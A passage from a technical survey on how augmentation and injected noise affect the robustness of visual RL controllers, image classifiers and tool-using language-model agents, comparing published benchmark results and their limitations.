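| SVEA with convolution | 895 | 687 | – |
| SVEA with overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

Convolution mainly alters colours and textures, and helped much more with new colours than with video. SODA with convolution scored about the same on easy video as random shifts alone. But overlay helped almost as much as convolution with new colours, even though a double exposure looks nothing like a recoloured scene, probably because blending in a photograph changes the colours as well as adding shapes. An augmentation can therefore help with a family of distractions it doesn't resemble, if it varies the same features.

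Controllers trained with overlays scored almost 50% lower on the hard video test. An overlay leaves the original floor faintly visible, so a controller can still use it for orientation. The hard test removes the floor completely, which may account for much of the loss.

An augmentation can also destroy information that the task needs. Hansen and Wang trained a simulated arm to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. When the scene had new colours, a controller trained on random crops scored 7.2, SODA with overlay scored 18.0, and SODA with convolution scored 1.4. The encoder may have learned from the random convolution filters to discard the colours that distinguish the cube from the disc.

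More recent work often combines augmentations. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) randomly applies either convolution or overlay to each batch of training images.

### World models and camera changes

Some newer controllers plan with a world model, a network that predicts how its internal description of the scene will change after each action. An unfamiliar background can distort the first description, and the error then grows with every predicted step. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying a small random shift to every image in a training batch and adding an overlay to half of them. One loss trains the model to predict the description of the next image, shifted but not overlaid, even when the current image has an overlay. Another loss keeps the descriptions of the same image with and without the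 overlay close together.

Park and colleagues trained all their controllers in undisturbed scenes and tested them on seven kinds of visual change, including moving lights and small camera shifts. On six control tasks, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 726 for SVEA and 599 for the world model VIGOR builds on. On four harder robot-arm tasks, it scored 132, compared with 83 for SVEA and 40 for the original world model. Naive augmentation, which applied overlays to every training image without the random shifts, cut the score to 48% of VIGOR's on two of the control tasks.

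Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness does not depend on which augmentation it uses, because versions with overlay, convolution and a third method all kept high average scores on three tasks. Their results for each kind of change are evidence against this. The average hid a weakness in the version with convolution, which did well on colours but dropped sharply on background video, as SODA and SVEA had done with convolution years before.

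None of these augmentations prepares a controller for a rotated camera. Park and colleagues tested rotations of up to 27° and 72°, and every method's performance dropped sharply. A rotation moves the parts of the body within the image and changes their apparent shapes, which overlays and colour filters don't do. Stone and colleagues found that training on camera changes can help, as did Fei and colleagues.

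### Learning what matters for the reward

Augmentation requires the trainer to decide in advance which changes are irrelevant. An alternative is to learn this from the rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action leads to the same rewards from both, now and later. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the definition as

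$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big((1-c)\,\big|r_1^a-r_2^a\big|+c\,W_1\big(P_1^a,P_2^a;d\big)\Big)$$

where $r_1^a$ and $r_2^a$ are the immediate rewards for action $a$ in the two states, and $P_1^a$ and $P_2^a$ are the probabilities of the next states. $W_1$ measures how far apart those two distributions are, using $d$ itself as the distance between individual states. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

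When a simulated walker is in the same pose in front of two different videos, every action earns the same reward in both scenes, so the first term is zero. If the walker's movements are fully predictable, the next states also share a pose and differ only in their video. If $d$ is the largest distance between any two states that differ only in this way, then $d$ is at most $c\,d$. Since $c$ is less than 1, $d$ must be zero, so the two scenes are identical under the metric.

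*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder so that distances between its descriptions of images match this metric. The encoder doesn't have to store the background, unlike world models that learn by redrawing the whole image.

However, reward-based methods have not done better than augmentation in tests on unseen distractions. Park and colleagues tested HRSSM, which adds a bisimulation loss to a world model called DreamerV3. On the control tasks, DreamerV3 scored 635, HRSSM 663, and DreamerV3 with VIGOR's augmentation and losses 768. On the robot-arm tasks, HRSSM scored 45, below plain DreamerV3's 64.

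This comparison puts HRSSM at a disadvantage because all the training used a fixed background. The metric doesn't directly constrain how an encoder represents a background it has never seen, and it can teach the encoder that two backgrounds are equivalent only if the training data contain both. Augmentation supplies such pairs artificially, and Hansen and colleagues describe it as creating a bisimulation relation between an image and its altered copy.

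*Dream to Generalize* (2025) trains a world model to give similar descriptions to images that call for the same behaviour, and reports beating all its baselines on hard video. But in Park and colleagues' wider set of tests, the method averaged 624, below both SVEA and plain DreamerV3.

Reward-based representations have limits even when the training includes distractions. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that they can retain noise that is correlated over time, because the method also trains a model to predict what comes next. A moving video is correlated in this way. The paper also notes that these representations keep mainly what the current reward depends on, so they may lack information that another task needs. For example, an encoder that learned to ignore a cube because it never affected the reward would be a poor starting point for learning to pick up the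 cube.

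## Does an image classifier trained on some disturbances resist others?

An image classifier names the object in a single picture. Because it takes no actions, researchers can use little compute to train many copies on different disturbances and test each copy on kinds absent from its training. These experiments are the oldest controlled tests of transfer between families of disturbances. Many use corruptions, which are perturbations of the whole image such as noise, blur or artificial snow.

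### Training on every distortion but one

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The training photographs had distortions such as blur, low contrast, rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, but the two look much alike to people.

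Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat human observers on that distortion, but they improved only slightly on a few others and got worse on some. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at about chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

The researchers then trained two networks on all the distortions except one kind of noise. Each network did well on the eight distortions in its training, which included the other kind of noise. But accuracy was only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. This is close to what we would expect if the networks had learned a separate filter for each kind of distortion.

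### When noise training helped with other corruptions

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 corruptions to those photographs at five levels of severity. Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise, and the other 12 are blurs, weather effects and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

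The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount from a bell curve to each pixel. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The figures for noise are calculated from the averages the researchers report with and without the noise corruptions.

| Test images | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
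| Undisturbed | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Three noise corruptions | about 27 | about 59 |
| Twelve other corruptions | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Noise training therefore closed about two-thirds of the robustness gap for noise but only about 15% of the gap for the other corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the strength of the noise. Geirhos and colleagues had turned the images grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, and their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels. Training on very heavy noise may prepare a classifier poorly for milder corruptions. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) found that networks were most accurate at a given level of corruption when they had been trained at about the same level.

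Strength probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the earlier networks also trained on mild noise. The later study began with a network that could already recognize objects, and left half of the images in every training batch undisturbed. It also measured small average gains over many corruptions, while the most striking failures in the earlier study were between two kinds of heavy noise. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

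Training with more varied noise did not help. The best results came from a single noise strength of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That strength gave 47.1% accuracy on the 12 other corruptions, compared with 45.2% for strengths drawn at random from five lower values.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the noise that caused the most classification errors. When this noise could form small clumps instead of affecting each pixel separately, the classifier did better on artificial snow, which the clumps resemble.

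### Measuring how similar two disturbances are

If resemblance explains transfer, it should predict which training will help with which corruption. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) began with a small experiment. They trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of each original, then tested them on motion blur, which none of the training included. Geometric changes to the copies helped, but colour changes did not. Copies that have shifted slightly look like a blur when overlaid.

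To measure such resemblances, they used a classifier with only standard training. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer when it looks at image $x$. A transformation $t$, such as a blur, is then described by the average change it causes in those numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is

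$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the transformations the scheme can produce, and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The measure, called minimal sample distance, depends only on the closest transformation in the sample. If a scheme produces three transformations at distances 9, 8 and 1 from a corruption, the average distance is 6 but the minimal sample distance is 1.

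The researchers chose the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (also called salt-and-pepper noise), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Randomized training may therefore help with a disturbance even if similar ones appear only occasionally during training.

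A measure of how close a training scheme is to a corruption was tested on 512 schemes, made from every combination of nine basic image changes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, closer schemes tended to produce lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for changes in brightness. The pattern was similar in visual control, where colour filters helped controllers more with new colours than with background videos.

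Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the severity so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new set (57.7%) as on the old one (58.1%). The table shows how much each special training method reduced these error rates, in percentage points.

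| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Images redrawn in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (overlaid chains of image changes) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment (changes made inside an image-processing network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
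| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost some of its advantage, and training on patches of noise lost almost all of it. AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment, which produce a wider range of changes, kept more than half of theirs. But even the strongest combination, which cut the error by 31 points on one wave-like noise, cut it by only about 2 on dark sparkles.

Training on a wider range of disturbances makes it more likely that one of them resembles a new corruption. The network can therefore transfer well even if it has learned only a collection of filters, as long as each filter also works on similar disturbances.

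This makes it important to check how different a held-out family is. ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation changes. Mintun and colleagues warn that these resemble the main 15, but researchers still use them as unseen corruptions, for example in *BIRD* (2025) and *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026). A method that succeeds on speckle noise after training on Gaussian noise has passed only an easy test of transfer.

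Some methods can fail on unseen corruptions even when those corruptions come from the same benchmark as the ones used for adaptation. *Family Matters* (2025) studied models that continue to update on the images they receive after training. The models adapted to ten corruptions while parts of each image were hidden, and were then tested on five others without further updates. Hiding whole patches gave the lowest average error, while hiding scattered pixels or fine detail left accuracy near chance on every unseen corruption.

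### Replacing the background

Unlike noise and blur, a background can distract a classifier without damaging the object. Backgrounds also make good spurious cues. For example, most photographs of fish show water. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, using nine broad categories such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

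The researchers then cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One network scored 89.9% when the new background came from the same category as the object and 75.6% when it came from a random category. Both sets of images contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the 14.3-point difference mostly reflects the misleading background.

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points, and by 22.3 points on images where every background came from a particular wrong category. The network also lost most of its ability to guess the object from the background alone, scoring only 15%. But it did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

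In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with replaced backgrounds without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their software cuts out the object and fills the hole with plausible scenery. During training, it pastes the object at a random position and a varied size onto a background from any category, and mixes these images with ordinary photographs. For one medium-sized vision transformer, accuracy on undisturbed ImageNet photographs rose from 77.6% to 81.1%.

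Accuracy depends heavily on how the objects are pasted. A smaller transformer scored 79.1% with ordinary training, but only 31.6% when objects were pasted onto complete photographs. Those photographs still showed their original main objects, so it was unclear which object the label referred to, and the pasting no longer reliably preserved the correct answer. The table shows how accuracy recovered as each improvement was added.

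| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto complete photographs | 31.6 |
| With more variation in object size | 43.0 |
| With the original objects removed from the backgrounds | 68.7 |
| With ordinary photographs mixed in | 81.2 |

The training reduced reliance on backgrounds, and Nauen and colleagues conclude that it also helped with disturbances other than the changes to objects and backgrounds made in training. The medium-sized transformer gained 11.2 points on ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur have little to do with backgrounds. It gained only 3.5 points on undisturbed photographs, so its robustness gap shrank too.

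Part of the benefit may come from better training in general, because the benefit was smaller when the standard training was already strong. On a test with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the medium-sized transformer gained 10.3 points when the standard augmentation was moderate but only 2.0 when it was stronger. With strong augmentation, the smaller transformer got slightly worse on several robustness tests.

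Removing one spurious cue can also make a network rely more on another. For example, a classifier that can no longer use the water behind a fish to identify it might start to use a watermark instead. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect and points out that any set of edits, such as replacing backgrounds or removing watermarks, covers only some of the cues in real data.

### Have very large training sets changed the picture?

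Many current vision models are first trained on hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP, for example, learns to match web images with their captions. Such models do much better on ImageNet-C than older networks, but web images include blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A high score may therefore reflect training on these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly for drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images with renditions filtered out, and again on 57 million images chosen at random from the same web collection. On photographs, the model trained without renditions scored 39.7% and the other scored 37.0%. On renditions, they scored 17.8% and 39.6%, respectively.

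Exposure thus accounted for more than half of the score on renditions. Photographs still helped, because models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The experiment was about image style and did not test whether removing noisy or blurred images would have a similar effect.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs, and another, called Stickers, scatters up to 1,200 patches of other photographs over it. With 16 categories to choose from, the best model averaged 67.5% accuracy and the best human observer 55.2%. An older network trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

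Large models can therefore resist some disturbances that they have probably never seen. But the models also differ in size, design and training method, so the amount of data may not be the main reason. On Stickers, the best model scored 53% and the best human 36%, yet Li and colleagues suspect that some models succeed by using the visible bits of background. If so, their resistance to stickers depends partly on a spurious cue.

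Training one large model directly on all six distortions still raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on the tiled pictures and from 51% to 94% on pictures redrawn as vertical lines. Most of the earlier errors were therefore avoidable, since the distorted images contained enough information to identify the object.

Training on a large dataset that includes a corruption doesn't guarantee resistance to it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP models were unusually vulnerable to Gaussian noise and traced much of the weakness to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Changing these constants made the models more robust.

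Large models still rely on backgrounds too. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original objects from 1,137 backgrounds and pasted other objects onto them. They ranked each pairing of object and background by how closely ten classifiers associate the new object's category with the original one. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, were less accurate on the least related pairings than on the most related, by about 9 to 19 points.

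In some of its errors, one vision transformer had identified the right object in many of the image patches but still gave the wrong final answer. Using the evidence from the patches to reconsider the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. However, most of the decline on unrelated backgrounds came from images in which the model had identified the object in few patches.

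## How is a distracting environment built for a language-model agent?

A robotics simulator can recolour a table without moving the cup on it, so the label for the cup's position stays correct. A language-model agent, however, reads its task, its tools and their results as text, and changing a few words can change which action is right. The designer of a randomized text environment therefore has to keep track of the right action in every variation.

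### Where the text can vary

A tool-using agent works in a loop. It reads the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. It then calls a tool, for example to look up a flight reservation, and reads the result before choosing its next step. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-calling agents, sorts perturbations by where they enter this loop. Some change the request or the tools before the first call, and others change the tool's output or how the software runs after it. If we count the list of tools and their descriptions separately, there are five places to vary the environment.

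| Place | Example of a change | Nearest equivalent in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Irrelevant details, indirect wording | Clutter, or a reworded instruction |
| List of tools | Extra tools that look useful | Clutter |
| Tool descriptions | New names, rewritten documentation | Textures |
| Tool outputs | System logs around the answer | Clutter or image noise |
| Runtime errors | A server that doesn't respond | Physics |

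Renaming a tool is like giving an object a new texture, because its function stays the same. Adding a decoy tool is like placing a second object next to the target. Runtime errors are more like changes in friction or weight, because the agent can't succeed by ignoring them and has to try again, find another route or report the problem. Training can combine several of these changes. For example, Lv and colleagues fine-tuned agents with rewritten tool names, rewritten documentation and anomalies in the feedback.

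The comparison with robotics breaks down when a change to the text alters the task itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, give examples from a task in which a traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The undisturbed tool output shows an economy ticket with one bag. The researchers changed this output in five ways:

- **Redundant:** the output gains timestamps and debugging codes.
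- **Misleading:** a note mentions that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags without fees.
- **Incomplete:** the cabin class is missing, but the number of bags is still there.
- **Failed:** the tool returns only an error message.
- **Erroneous:** the output shows a first-class ticket with three bags.

The right answer is still one bag in the redundant, misleading and incomplete versions. After a failed call, the agent can answer only if a later one succeeds. The erroneous version replaces the fact the traveller asked for with a false one, without any sign of the mistake. An agent that reads it carefully will answer "three", and a grader expecting "one" will mark this wrong. Wang and colleagues required every perturbation to leave the task solvable, but the erroneous version meets that requirement only if the agent can find the true number elsewhere, for example by repeating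 the call.

Changes to the request can also make a task easier. On food-delivery tasks, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 39% of the time with ordinary simulated users and 56% when the users added redundant information. Perhaps users who repeat themselves give the agent more chances to notice what they want.

Adding a tool can damage the environment. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a large agent model in tens of thousands of artificial environments where the tools share databases (*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, 2026). A tool for cancelling orders, for example, needs orders to cancel. If the designer adds tools at random, some will depend on records that don't exist, and fixing one gap can create others. Valid tool calls may then fail, so training penalizes correct solutions. To avoid this, Meituan starts with a chain of tools that solves the task and adds another tool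 only when everything it depends on is already in place.

### Keeping the right answer fixed

*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* presents COVERT, a system that makes tasks in two stages. In the first stage, a language model writes simple tasks that need only one tool. Each task includes the user's request, the available tool, the correct tool call, the tool's output and the correct final answer. Software checks the format and the arguments, and another language model checks that the call and the answer make sense.

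The second stage makes these tasks harder with six families of changes. Each altered task uses one family.

| Family | What changes | What stays fixed | How the trainer checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor tools | The list gains similar but unhelpful tools | Tool call and answer | Exact match |
| Rewritten requests | The wording becomes indirect or ambiguous | Tool call and answer | Exact match |
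| New formats | The output has a different layout | Tool call and answer | Exact match |
| Noisy outputs | Long system logs surround the output | Tool call and answer | Exact match |
| Erroneous outputs | The tool returns a failure message or wrong content | Tool call | Judge model |
| Problematic requests | A necessary detail is missing, or no tool is suitable | Original tool call, for reference | Judge model |

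The designer can adjust the difficulty within a family, for example by adding more decoy tools or making the logs longer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for Tesla's stock price, and the correct call is `get_stock_price(TSLA)`. A harder version refers to Tesla indirectly and adds decoy tools to the list. The agent now has to work out which company the user means and which tool to call, but the correct call and answer don't change. A program can therefore compare the agent's call and answer with the stored ones, allowing for harmless differences such as the order of the arguments.

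In another version, the tool returns only "Connection error". The agent should still make the same call, but it never receives the $250 price, so it should report the failure without inventing one. It could word this report in many ways, so exact matching won't work. Instead, a judge model accepts or rejects the response after reading it along with the original call and a label for the type of problem.

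The total reward is

$$R=\lambda_{\text{fmt}}\,r_{\text{fmt}}+\lambda_{\text{cor}}\,r_{\text{cor}}$$

where $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the tool call has a valid format and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 if the exact match or the judge finds the behaviour correct. The two constants $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. A well-formed call to a decoy tool earns only the format part. In conversations with several tool calls, $r_{\text{cor}}$ is the average over the calls.

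This design has some weaknesses. The judge is a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers have not systematically compared its decisions with people's. The decoys may also be easier to detect than real unsuitable tools, because the simulated environment returns a generic error message after a wrong call, whereas a real tool would often return something plausible.

It is also hard to guarantee that the answer stays fixed. In one of the paper's sample records, a user asks for a publishing plan and the tool returns only a notice about system maintenance, but the recorded answer describes a finished 12-week calendar with 36 posts. An agent couldn't get these details from what it had read, so rewarding it for matching this answer would encourage it to make things up.

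### What COVERT's results can and can't attribute

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on COVERT's tasks, then tested them on BFCL v3 and ACEBench, two standard collections of tool-use problems whose tools did not appear in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, overall | 56.5 | 59.9 |
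| BFCL v3, recognizing that no tool is suitable | 69.3 | 81.2 |
| BFCL v3, conversations with several turns | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| ACEBench, overall | 53.0 | 59.3 |
| ACEBench, special cases such as faulty outputs | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| ACEBench, longer agent tasks | 14.0 | 13.0 |

On BFCL v3, the model improved most at recognizing when no tool fits, a skill that COVERT's problematic requests train directly. Its accuracy at recognizing when a tool fits fell from 83.3% to 72.2%. That may be a difference of only two questions, because all the scores in this category are multiples of one eighteenth. The model also got slightly worse at longer tasks, which is unsurprising because the training tasks are short and don't simulate a situation that changes over many turns.

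COVERT also improved a version of the 14B model that had already been trained to imitate 1.5 million recordings of tool use. Its scores rose from 59.5 to 62.1 on BFCL v3 and from 48.8 to 61.8 on ACEBench. Scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions hardly changed after COVERT training alone.

However, the researchers did not train a model on only the simple tasks from the first stage. Ordinary practice with tool calls might have produced much of the improvement without any distractors. The results show that COVERT's tasks are useful for training, but not how much the six families contribute.

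### Choosing realistic failures

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) uses failures recorded from agent runs, whereas a designer who invents failures may leave out common ones. The researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families by wording, then inserted the errors at random into training tasks.

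Training drew on the eight families of errors about equally, rather than at their natural frequencies, so that agents also had enough practice with rare ones.

The researchers kept a disturbed task only if the agent could recover from the failure in a way they could verify. According to *Bench2Robust* (2026), an earlier method called PALADIN trained agents on recordings with inserted failures and recoveries, but did not control whether the tasks could still be solved. If a permanent failure makes a task impossible, the agent should stop and report it. But if only completed tasks are rewarded, the agent gets the same reward for doing this as for giving up too early.

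### Mixing clean and noisy rollouts

Too much disturbance can prevent an agent from learning the task. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called NoisyAgent, which was tested on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In this method, "noise" includes faults as well as distractors. A separate language model makes the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and turns some tool results into failures or makes them incomplete, misleading or redundant. The user's underlying goal stays the same.

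For each task, the model makes many rollouts, and at most half of them contain noise. The trainer then gives every rollout an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages its actions. NoisyAgent computes the advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{clean}}=\frac{r_i-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}},\qquad
\hat A_j^{\text{noise}}=\frac{r_j-\mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

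Here $r$ is the reward of a rollout, $\mu$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four clean rollouts have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and four noisy ones have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the trainer pools all eight, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure has −1. If the trainer treats the groups separately, the average is 0.75 for the clean group and 0.25 for the noisy group, and both standard deviations are about 0.43.

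| Rollout | Advantage when pooled | Advantage when separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1 | −0.58 |

With separate groups, the rare success under noise counts three times as much as a routine success without it. Pooling also makes the advantages of the noisy rollouts add up to −2, so the update mostly discourages what the agent did in them, even though noise partly caused their low rewards. When the groups are separate, the advantages in each add up to zero, and the agent learns from comparing attempts made under similar conditions.

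### Raising the noise as the agent improves

Training begins without noise. For each type of noise, the trainer then tracks the robustness gap, which is the difference in success rate between clean and noisy rollouts. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the trainer makes that type of noise more severe and includes it in more rollouts. For instance, if an agent succeeds in 40% of clean rollouts and 36% of noisy ones, the noise increases. If it then succeeds in only 28% of rollouts with the stronger noise, the noise stays at that level until the gap falls below 5 points again.

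This resembles the automatic domain randomization that Akkaya and colleagues used for the robot hand, which widened the range of a physical parameter when the policy did well at the edge of that range. But their method used the policy's performance itself, and could also narrow the range. NoisyAgent uses the difference between the success rates on clean and noisy tasks, which can be small because the agent fails at nearly everything. Before training, the 8B model completed 1.75% of clean travel-booking tasks and 0.75% of noisy ones. The gap is only 1 point, so the rule would increase the noise even though the model can barely do the tasks.

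Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the 8B model. The table shows percentage success rates on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 | 0.75 |
| Noise at a fixed level | 20.00 | 21.50 | 1.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 | 5.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 | 1.50 |
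| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 | 2.00 |

Adding noise to some training rollouts raised success in the noisy test without lowering it in the clean one. But adding noise to every rollout was worse than adding none, even in the noisy test. The gap between that model's clean and noisy scores was small only because it had learned little. Its clean score was just one point above the untrained model's. The schedule made a difference of only 1.5 points in the noisy test and 0.75 in the clean test, so its benefit is less certain than the benefit of keeping some rollouts clean.

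Training without noise improved both scores but widened the gap between them from 2 points to more than 5. The agent had learned to do the task mainly under the conditions it had trained in.

The benefit varied between domains. On in-store services, the 8B model's success rate under noise was 16.25% with NoisyAgent, up from 15.0% with the same training without noise. But its success rate without noise also rose by a point, so the gap between the two conditions barely changed, from 8.0 points to 7.75.

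On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model trained with NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per task on average, compared with 13.7 after training without noise. In one example, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools sometimes produced errors. The untrained model found the orders and got the customer's agreement, but then recommended desk lamps and never made the return. The trained model completed it. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks where only the trained model succeeded under noise, the untrained model similarly gathered the information but failed to carry out the crucial action. That comparison doesn't include a model trained without noise, so some of the improvement may come from training in general rather than the noise.

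### A test with the same kinds of noise

Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent on AgentNoiseBench, which Wang and colleagues had made by adding noise to existing benchmarks. The two papers share eight authors and list nearly the same types of noise.

| Source | Noise in NoisyAgent's training | Noise in AgentNoiseBench |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| User | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
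| User | Redundant | Redundant |
| User | Out of scope (listed only in the appendix) | Change of topic, testing of limits |
| Tool | Failed | Failed |
| Tool | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Tool | Misleading, including incorrect facts | Misleading, erroneous |
| Tool | Redundant | Redundant |

The individual disturbances can still be new to an agent. Wang and colleagues searched for the instructions that made a noise-generating model most harmful to o3 while leaving the tasks solvable, and used these instructions to test every agent. But if an agent has trained on other error messages, a new one is just another example of a familiar type of noise. No type of noise in the test was clearly held out of training.

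The tasks overlap as well. NoisyAgent mainly describes artificial training environments, but its appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench as the training data for the main results. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. The noisy tests use the same two benchmarks and the same six domains. The appendix doesn't explain whether or how the researchers separated training tasks from test tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can learn to cope with noise like that in their training, but they provide little evidence about whether this ability is general.

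It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling distractors better. Across the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, failed tool calls hurt performance the most, while redundant output hurt it comparatively little. NoisyAgent may therefore have improved scores mainly by teaching the model to recover from failures. Separate results for each type of noise would settle the question, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

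Even a breakdown by type would need careful interpretation, because some of AgentNoiseBench's detailed scores look odd. Every model scores exactly the same on the airline tasks with a user who tests the agent's limits as with an ordinary user, and exactly the same on the in-store tasks with redundant tool output as with undisturbed output. Such matches are unlikely if the researchers ran these conditions independently.

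### What model developers report

Developers of large models have also adopted this kind of training. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), a member of the M2 team at the Chinese company MiniMax recalls starting with the theory that training with more tools would make agents generalize. The team came to believe that agents also need to handle perturbations of everything around the tools.

M2 reasons between tool calls so it can reassess its plan after an unexpected result. MiniMax advises users to keep this reasoning in the conversation and blames many complaints about poor performance on software that deletes it. However, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models were often less robust to noise than models without reasoning. The reasoning models tended to treat noise as an important clue and build an elaborate but wrong argument on it.

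Meituan provides more direct evidence in its report on LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a model with 560 billion parameters. The company added noise from users and tools during reinforcement learning, starting with mild disturbances and making them stronger as the gap between clean and noisy performance narrowed. It also trained a version without noise. The table shows success rates in per cent and the noisy score as a share of the clean one.

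| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training without noise | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Share kept | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Share kept | 63% | 47% | 70% |

Training without noise made the model better at the tasks but more dependent on undisturbed conditions, as it had for the much smaller model on food delivery. Adding noise to the training reversed this dependence without reducing the clean scores. The benefit was large on VitaBench. On τ²-Bench, the model kept about the same share of its clean score under noise as it had before reinforcement learning, so the training noise mainly prevented a loss of robustness.

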